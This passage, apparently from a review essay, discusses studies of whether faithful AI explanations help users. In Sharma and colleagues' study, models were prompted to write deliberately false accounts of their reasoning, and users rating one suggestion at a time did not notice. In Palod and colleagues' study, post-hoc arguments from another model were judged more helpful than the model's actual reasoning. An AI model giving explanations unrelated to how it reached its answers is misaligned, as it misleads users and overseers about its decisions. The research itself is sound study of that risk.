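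All these experiments varied the form of the explanation or whether the answer was right. To learn whether faithfulness itself helps readers, researchers would have to vary faithfulness too. Sharma, Siu and colleagues came fairly close in *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024). They asked 99 people to imagine being news reporters who needed a headline, and showed them suggestions from language models in 11 styles. Some suggestions came with the model's account of its reasoning, and others came with an account that the prompt had told the model to make deliberately false.

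When people rated the suggestions one at a time, the style made no significant difference to how much they trusted the assistant, and most trusted it whatever it wrote. When they compared several suggestions side by side, they ranked the false accounts below the others. Moderators and users normally see one rationale per decision, as in the one-at-a-time ratings, where people didn't notice the false accounts.

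Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the ordinary accounts were faithful without testing this. The false accounts may also have read worse, in which case people were ranking the accounts by how plausible they sounded. Since a headline has no right answer, the study could measure only people's reported trust, not whether they relied on the assistant when they should have.

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 produced the answers, and the full reasoning was the text R1 wrote while working them out. A different model, DeepSeek V3, was given R1's answers and wrote the one-sided arguments for them. R1's reasoning may be an imperfect record of how it reached an answer, but V3's argument played no part in producing that answer. Yet when Palod and colleagues asked whether the explanation had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer, 83.0 percent of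 responses were positive for V3's arguments and only 56.5 percent for R1's reasoning.

When people found R1's reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of its answers and judged 55.8 percent correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6 percent and judged 66.7 percent correctly. Finding the reasoning helpful was, if anything, a sign of worse judgment. A platform that chose explanations by which ones users found clearest could end up with well-written arguments that had nothing to do with the model's decisions.
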